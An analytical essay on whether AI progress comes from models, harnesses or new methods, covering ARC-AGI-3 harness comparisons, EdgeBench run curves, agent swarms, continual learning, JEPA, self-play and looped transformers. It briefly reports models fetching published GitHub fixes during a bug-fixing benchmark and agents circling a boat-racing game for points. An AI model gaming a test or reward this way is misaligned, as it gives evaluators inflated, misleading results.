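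To use a tool, the model writes a command as text, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the context. With a code interpreter, a model can write a ten-line program that checks a million cases without error. With web search, it can find facts missing from its weights, and sometimes the answers to the test it is taking. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, gave models real software bugs to fix. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

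A harness can also run many copies of a model at once. The copies can attempt the same problem or split it up, but something then has to pick the best answer or combine the parts.

### The 2023 estimate

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of improving a model after its initial training by their "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20. It showed no significant gain in translation, although it had a translation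 tool.

| Technique | How it works | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model writes out its steps | Over 9 on several tests | 10 times |
| Toolformer | The model calls outside tools | Over 20 on some tests | Unchanged |
| WebGPT | The model browses the web and cites pages | Over 13 on one test | Unchanged |
| LATS | An agent explores different actions and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
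| Verification | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training they required usually took less than 1% of the original compute. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warned that most of these techniques help with a few tasks, while more training compute tends to help with many.

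These figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models to do much of this themselves. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought without a special prompt, so its score already includes that gain. How much of a result comes from the model and how much from the software around it therefore changes over time.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The clearest recent comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, whose games have no instructions, so players must discover the rules and remember them. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes a model saves, but not its hidden reasoning.

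OpenAI had examined the effects of this in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. The harness kept a record of Sol's moves and brief notes, but it also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so these conditions were also unfamiliar to Sol.

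The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. By default, ARC Prize gives models no web search or code execution. The results by reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
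| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Going from low to max effort raised the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Extra reasoning seems to make up for lost memory, since a model that no longer has its plan can work it out again with enough reasoning before each move.

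Constantin points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with the most reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction may explain much of the gain at that setting. However, ARC Prize did not test preserved reasoning and compaction separately.

The Provider Adapter was also 34% to 60% cheaper at every reasoning level. On the combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and ran about 3.66 times as fast. With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning lowered the total cost, probably because a model that plans better makes fewer moves.

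ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% means little. Chance may also partly explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning.

A weaker model may gain less from the same memory. According to OpenAI, the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin notes that those scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, switching from Sol to Astra accounts for 55 of the 92 points between them, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37. Changing the harness first gives a different split, because that added only about 25 points to Sol's score. There is no single correct split, since the same harness helps a better model more.

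### Programs that models write for themselves

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University that lets the model run code. Astra wrote tools for each game, such as programs to read the board, simulate the rules and plan moves. In tu93, the maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements and check its predictions against what happened. The people who tested the games had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so comparing them with Astra in this setup isn't fair. The Provider Adapter is closer to their situation in one respect, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

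*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of the harness helped. The harness records every move, the plan behind it and the resulting board in a log, which the model can search with code. The paper compared this setup with the same coding agent without the log. That agent could still run code and write its own notes. On the public games, with at most 500 moves per game, the log raised each of three models' scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points.

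GPT-5.5 was then given the log with different sets of tools. It scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search the text for patterns, 38.3% with Python and 41.2% when it could also write and edit files. Without the log, it scored 24.0% even with all the tools. Most of the benefit therefore came from having both the complete log and the full set of tools.

In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks at once through a maze. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation of the game, although the prompt did not require one, and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. The model scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.50% on the official test at launch, reached 42.4% on the public games with PRO-LONG. The two tests use different games, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

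A log can also carry lessons from one session to the next. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play five consecutive games of NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. Its best result averaged 24.5% when it kept the log throughout, compared with 13.5% without one. The log helps, but the model's weights don't change, so it has to look everything up again.

### Longer runs and a flattening curve

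A model that can keep notes and test its own work might go on improving for as long as it runs. ByteDance's research group Seed tested this in *EdgeBench* (2026), using 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, mathematical proof and games. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. Agents could run their own tests and submit work to a judge that used hidden criteria and sent back feedback.

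The score at any time is the agent's best result so far. Averaged over the tasks, it closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the running time, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how abruptly it rises. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. A ceiling of 55, a t_mid of 0.8 hours and a β of 1 reproduce all four scores to within half a point. On that curve, another twelve hours would add less than two points.

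The same type of curve fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. Several other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. A formula without a ceiling, in which each doubling of time adds the same number of points, fitted clearly worse, so the flattening is not just a result of Seed's choice of formula. The curve describes only the average, though. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then suddenly improve.

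The ceiling is also specific to a particular model in a particular harness. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 39.3 after twelve, so more running time was a poor substitute for a better model. Part of Opus 4.8's lead may have come from its larger context window. In a separate comparison on 42 tasks, it scored 4 to 6 points higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one.

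*EdgeBench* tested whether agents learn during a run or just get more chances to be lucky. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 worked either for twelve hours without a break or in six separate two-hour attempts, with only the best one counted. It scored 43.0 in the continuous runs and 36.1 in the separate attempts, so it did use what it had learned.

Newer models also learned faster. Seed chose 18 tasks on which models did about equally well on their first attempt, then measured how much they improved in two hours. The improvement was roughly eight times as large for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. Progress within a single run levels off within a day, but this doesn't show that progress from one model to the next is levelling off.

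### Whether more agents make a system more capable

Running many agents helps most when a program can recognise a correct answer. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 agents succeeds, and a 99% chance with 500. These figures are probably too optimistic in practice, because copies of one model are likely to get stuck in similar places. If a problem needs an idea that none of the copies will have, adding more copies does nothing.

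Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that agent swarms add speed more than intelligence. He writes that swarms finish many problems sooner, but that the gains on harder problems "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". He also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. That comparison is weaker evidence about swarms, because the number of experiments may depend on how many chips are available.

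*Avalon-M1* (2026) points to the same conclusion. On 49 EdgeBench tasks lasting up to 12 hours, it compared a single agent with organisations in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires others. The best organisation overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes, but the final differences were small.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large swarm, looks like a counterexample, but it doesn't establish whether one agent with more time would also have found the solution. In practice, though, enough extra speed can amount to a new ability. If a proof would take one agent 10,000 days (about 27 years) and the work can be divided perfectly, 10,000 agents can finish it in a day. Naam's doubts apply most strongly to problems that can't be divided this way. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise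 his estimate.

### When a better harness hardly helps

The harness has a large effect on ARC-AGI-3, but not on all tasks. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses, from a minimal one that offers only a command line to the full product Claude Code. On the 45 hardest bugs, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome for 13% of them, the same share as rerunning the same harness did. No harness was best for most of the models.

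There were exceptions. A harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than the minimal harness on the hardest bugs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in Claude Code on a test of software tasks. Liu and Han warn that many published gaps come from single runs, and cite a study in which ten repeats of one setup differed by up to 6 points.

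Changing the model usually matters more in this kind of work than changing the software around it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the score in one coding harness rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of a more elaborate harness tends to shrink as models improve, though not steadily in every model family. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3 with OpenCode and 33.7 with a minimal harness.

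The two sets of results are consistent if performance depends on whether the harness provides the basic functions a model requires. All three coding harnesses let a model run commands and see what it has done, and its unfinished work stays in the files. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 removes reasoning that would normally stay in Astra's context. Restoring something that essential can produce a very large gain, but a developer can do it only once. Further gains from the harness would require new kinds of tools or memory, or models that use the existing ones better.

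### The model, the system or the engineers

The Decoder reports a result that supports people who credit the engineers for a model's performance. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the engineers' strategies did not transfer. ARC Prize at first kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built the harness.

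Chollet later took a narrower position in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that all of a provider's customers can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that comparisons are less equal when companies' models are tested with different settings.

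This distinction is sensible because general settings cannot give Astra knowledge of how a game works. PRO-LONG is harder to classify. Duke's researchers designed it for long exploratory tasks, but it also improved results on NetHack and worked with models from several companies. When a harness helps on a wider range of tasks, less of its benefit can come from its designers' knowledge of any one task.

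Astra's 99.9% score came from the model and its harness together. Sol got only 38.3% with the same kind of settings, and Astra could not get 99.9% without them. Constantin's headline, which credits the harness and not the model, therefore can't be right as it stands. Customers also use the model and harness together, and their combined score is enough for OpenAI's Charter because an employer cares whether the work gets done. That score is less useful to someone who wants to know what the model itself has learned.

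Gary Marcus thinks the shorthand notes that Astra wrote during the games support his view. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says he has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them.

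Astra's notes support Marcus's view that symbols are useful, but they count against his 2022 argument that developers must add a separate symbolic system, because the trained model wrote and used its own notation unaided. The Python results favour him more, since an interpreter is a symbolic system outside the network and it added 11 points to GPT-5.5's score. However, Astra scored above 96% in the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning without running any code.

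Marcus adds that outsiders know little about how Astra works, which also limits what he can infer from its notes. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Later results from METR and Epoch AI on work that is hard to check give his view some support.

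## Whether new architectures or training methods are needed

A harness can give a model notes to read, but the model's weights don't change after training. Some researchers think this will keep language models from reaching AGI. They believe a general intelligence has to learn from few examples (sample efficiency) and keep learning for as long as it is in use (continual learning). If scaling improves neither, developers will need a new training method or a new architecture (the design of the network itself).

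### How much a learner has to read

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person sees and hears about 2,000 words an hour. Over roughly 100,000 waking hours, that adds up to about 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion, about 165,000 times the human figure, and Patel puts the gap at close to a millionfold.

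Driving shows a similar gap. A writer for Transformer passed her driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. But many of the road miles come from ordinary trips, so they overstate how much practice the system needed.

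Comparing word counts also makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Nobody learns all of law, medicine and dozens of programming languages from 200 million words. People start with brains shaped by evolution, and they learn from sights and touch as well as words. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on what they try, while pretraining mostly uses material the learner had no part in choosing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what is relevant in the human world, not at learning in general.

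These points narrow the gap but probably don't close it. Humans did not evolve to write Python, yet an experienced programmer can learn it from one textbook. If a head start explained the whole gap, a pretrained model should need equally little training for each new skill, because it has already been trained on so much.

Within a context window, the best models learn about as fast as people. Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed about half as many moves as the human baseline in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The inefficiency in how models learn therefore seems to lie mainly in how training changes the weights. A trained model can make good use of a few new examples, but it loses what it has learned from them when the context ends.

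### Sutton's argument and the notebook reply

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel gives what he considers the strongest version of the argument, which is that no amount of scaling will let language models learn on the job, so AGI needs a new architecture that can. Such a system would learn as it went along, as people and animals do, so it would not need a special training phase.

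The argument is valid if AGI requires learning on the job and only changes to the weights count as learning. Greg Brockman disputes the second condition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says it is a detail whether memory is stored in the weights, or even whether the system is a transformer. He cares about whether the system adapts to its user. He says people would have thought two years earlier that very long context windows were essential, but that letting a model write things down has gone "unreasonably far".

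Long context windows also help. Astra accepts 922,000 tokens of input, which at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour would hold about 460 hours of what a person hears and reads, or eleven and a half working weeks. An agent would fill the window much sooner with its own reasoning and the output of its tools. Khoja and Hiscott therefore think a system needs dedicated long-term memory, perhaps through lasting changes to its weights.

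Notes work best for things one can write down, such as a client's preferences or the rules of a game, and less well for skills. A violinist can't replace years of practice with a page of instructions, and the same may be true of an editor's sense of which article will interest readers. Sutton's argument is therefore stronger for jobs that depend on judgment built up over a long time than for jobs in which a good briefing is enough.

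Patel accepts much of this criticism but not the conclusion. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he argued that imitating human text and learning from experience complement each other. He said that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", with each predicted token as a complete attempt. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

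The comparison with reinforcement learning leaves out an important difference. When a model predicts the wrong word in pretraining, the text continues as its author wrote it, so the model isn't trained on what would have followed from its own choice. But Patel's argument requires only that imitation gives a model a useful start, and the success of reinforcement learning on pretrained models is good evidence that it does.

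### Changing the weights during use

The most direct remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. At the end of a day, a program could turn that day's records into training examples, calculate the loss and adjust the weights, as in ordinary training. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei as suggesting that a model might even update its weights within a single context.

Training a model further while it is in use already works on a small scale. In the 2024 ARC competition, for example, entrants trained their models further on each puzzle's examples. They had an easier problem than the developer of an AI assistant would, because their models didn't have to retain anything from one puzzle for the next.

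Lasting updates to a model's weights can make it lose earlier knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many things at once, so a week of training on shipping contracts can damage what a model knows about chemistry. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material into the new, but this takes more compute as the amount the model has to retain grows.

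For a company with millions of customers, updating one shared model also risks passing one customer's secrets to another. Keeping a separate copy for each customer would avoid this, but a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 takes about 1.6 terabytes per copy at one byte per parameter. Storing changes to only 0.1% of the weights would cut that to 1.6 gigabytes per customer, though it would also limit how much the model could learn.

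Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. This algorithm repeatedly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that some are always free to learn something new. It mainly helps networks that are losing their ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting what they already know. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. They have not yet shown that their ideas work near that scale.

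Khoja and Hiscott are more optimistic about the existing approach. They divide advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as OpenAI's first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts such as pretrained transformers. They expect continual learning to require a standard breakthrough, though they call it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. They base this forecast mostly on how much effort companies are putting into the problem, which is weaker evidence than a working method would be.

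### Predicting the gist of a scene

Yann LeCun wants to change what a model predicts. If a video shows a car approaching a junction on a windy day, a model that predicts every pixel has to predict how each leaf will move, which is impossible and gives it no information about the car.

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, avoids this. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of the video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor, uses that summary to predict the summary of a hidden part. The loss is the distance between the predicted summary and the actual one, so the system can ignore the leaves. Training needs a safeguard, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every scene the same summary.

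If the predictor also takes an action as input, a robot can use it to plan. The software predicts the summary that would follow from each of several movements and picks the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move particular objects it had never encountered. This is an example of generalisation from a system that does not predict words. Moving objects is still much simpler than planning a product launch, the kind of task LeCun's supporters hope such models will eventually handle.

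Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. This result shows a weakness in existing models, but it doesn't show that JEPA will fix it.

World models may also need to be scaled up. Oliver Cameron, who runs the startup Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and companies are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. If this approach succeeds, it will be evidence against language models as the route to AGI, but not against scaling.

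### Learning without human examples

David Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without human data. Its approach is modeled on AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017. AlphaZero started with random moves and played games against itself. A network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search program used those estimates to look ahead and find better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results and the outcomes of the games, which made the next search stronger. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish without studying any human games.

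Skill at chess is of no use for folding proteins, but Silver is betting that the method used to learn chess will transfer to other tasks. Chess suits the method well because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and every game has a clear result. Few jobs have all of these properties. The reward can also encourage the wrong behavior. When OpenAI trained agents on a boat-racing game, they circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race.

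Another disadvantage of starting from nothing is that the network may never earn a reward to learn from. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to earn some reward. A network that writes random symbols will practically never produce a valid proof. Random play in chess does earn some reward, because even two random players sometimes finish a game with a winner.

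Practice in a simulator is one way around this, but Sutton doubts that it is enough. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. He and Silver both favour learning from experience, but his hypothesis is a reason to prefer real-world experience, which is much slower to collect.

Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet. His approach could produce ideas that no human text contains, which imitation alone may never do. So far, the evidence for this approach comes mostly from games.

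### Adding symbols

Yuan Cao proposes adding a symbolic procedure to a language model. He thinks the human mind works by continually updating a graph of concepts, in which new nodes allow new connections. His system could update a graph like this after deployment, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

The strongest evidence for combining language models with symbolic systems is Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The symbolic system Lean checked the proof, but Claude and Levent Alpöge supplied its concepts. The result therefore supports using symbolic systems to check a language model's work more than it supports Cao's graph. It also weakens his claim that language models cannot come up with truly new ideas, although Alpöge guided the approach.

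### Changes inside the transformer

Developers have changed the transformer a good deal without replacing it. According to Beren, they mostly scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024, after which large laboratories became more willing to alter the architecture.

One widespread change is the mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's blocks. By the usual rule for training compute, a version of DeepSeek-V4 that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would have taken about 33 times as much compute to train. The full version would probably also perform better, so the design isn't 33 times as efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use an estimate from earlier research that a mixture of experts is worth about as much as doubling the training compute.

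Other changes concern attention, the part of a transformer that finds relevant earlier tokens. Standard attention compares each token with every token before it, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a text of a million. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead compresses what the model stores about each token, so long texts take less memory.

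Looped transformers use each block more than once. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs text through its full sequence of 22 blocks twice. This gives 44 steps of processing with the weights of only 22 blocks. The model needs less memory for weights than one with 44 separate blocks, but about as much computation.

Estimates of the benefit vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, called SMELT, in which both designs had about the same number of parameters, the same compute per token and the same memory needs for stored text. The looped models needed only 6.8% to 18% less training compute. This saving is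 useful but hardly amounts to a new paradigm, since it is equivalent to giving a standard model 7% to 22% more compute.

Looping also seems to help only some abilities. In experiments that Raschka describes, it improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a model could store. All of these changes make the transformer more efficient or better at reasoning, but they leave its weights fixed after training, so they don't answer Sutton's objection.

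### Compute or better methods

Past progress gives some idea of how much new methods matter. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a given number of parameters and tokens counts for more each year:

effective parameters = N × e^(at), effective data = D × e^(bt)

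Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b measure how fast methods improve. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

By extrapolation, better methods from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Measured in factors of ten, compute contributed 6 of the combined 10.3. In a separate calculation, compute and data accounted for 60% to 95% of the reduction in the models' prediction errors, and better methods accounted for the rest.

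The ranges are wide because developers usually introduced new methods and larger models at the same time, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects. Ho and colleagues also couldn't distinguish better algorithms from better training text.

Gundlach and colleagues removed individual methods from small transformers and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most methods cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the methods' effects partly overlapped.

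Unlike most of the other methods, the transformer gave a larger advantage at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. At the amount of compute typical in 2023, they estimate, switching from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times more efficient. Dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann's team recommended added a further factor of 3.7, and all the other methods together added a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360. The transformer and the Hoffmann team's division of compute, the two methods whose benefit grows with scale, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

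These are bold extrapolations, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and a slightly different slope would change the totals a lot. The growing advantage is easier to believe, since it appeared within the tested range. Raschka reports a similar pattern for one type of looped transformer, which performed worse than the standard design at 135 million parameters but matched it in larger models.

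If some methods help only at scale, the contributions of compute and methods can't be fully separated. Without large computers, researchers would have missed most of the transformer's benefit, and much of the extra compute would have been wasted if they had used it to train LSTMs. A shortage of chips would therefore slow progress in methods too. Researchers might also reject a good architecture because it did badly in a small-scale test. That is a reason not to dismiss JEPA or Oak Lab's approach for modest results so far, though it is not evidence that either will do better at larger scale.

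The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. A study that uses LSTMs as the baseline can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even when no new algorithms have been invented.

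Data complicates the division further. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of seven model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest compute budget, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Epoch AI likewise thinks most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data quality.

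Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. They think it mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory. That benefit doesn't appear in small models. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse material.

### Astra's training run

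GPT-6 Astra is the most important recent case, but it is very hard to tell how much credit belongs to scale and how much to new methods. OpenAI used more compute than in any earlier run, but it told Fox Business that Astra also brought together "years of research and big bets". Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising the training, a first for OpenAI. Brockman told Stratechery that the company would not discuss the architecture.

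Part of Astra's architecture may be new. Kahn, following a report by The Information, writes that Astra uses looping in part of its network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary blocks. He credits Astra's quality mainly to better training methods and data. If SMELT's figures apply, Raschka is probably right that looping made only a small difference, since even a 22% gain is small compared with the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

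To separate the effects of new methods and extra compute, OpenAI would have to train four models: one with the old methods and the old amount of compute, one with only the new methods, one with only the extra compute, and one with both. The large run with old methods would be very expensive and produce a model that nobody wanted. Small trial runs are affordable, but they can miss methods that help only at scale. Astra therefore supports the claim that scaling together with new methods still works, but provides little evidence about whether either alone would have been enough.

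### What still counts as scaling

Suppose a later model trains on its own experiences every night and remembers them for years. A defender of scaling could call it a transformer with more data, while Sutton could say that it learns on the job, as he had demanded. If every successful change counts as scaling language models, no result could disprove the claim that scaling works. But if any change counts as a new paradigm, even mixture of experts would disprove it.

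People could avoid this by listing the existing ingredients before the next advance. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, did something like that in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, where he named transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning. A system that reached AGI with those three and a notebook would prove him right, but if it needed a new way to store experience in its weights, that would be evidence against him, even if it was the largest transformer ever built. The date of the list matters because reasoning models were a new method in 2024, so someone making the same claim in 2022 would have had to leave them out.

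Companies that scale language models are also exploring other approaches. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis estimates about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. His estimate is hard to test unless he says beforehand what counts as a big idea, because an advance the size of the first reasoning models could be classed as either a big idea or ordinary innovation.
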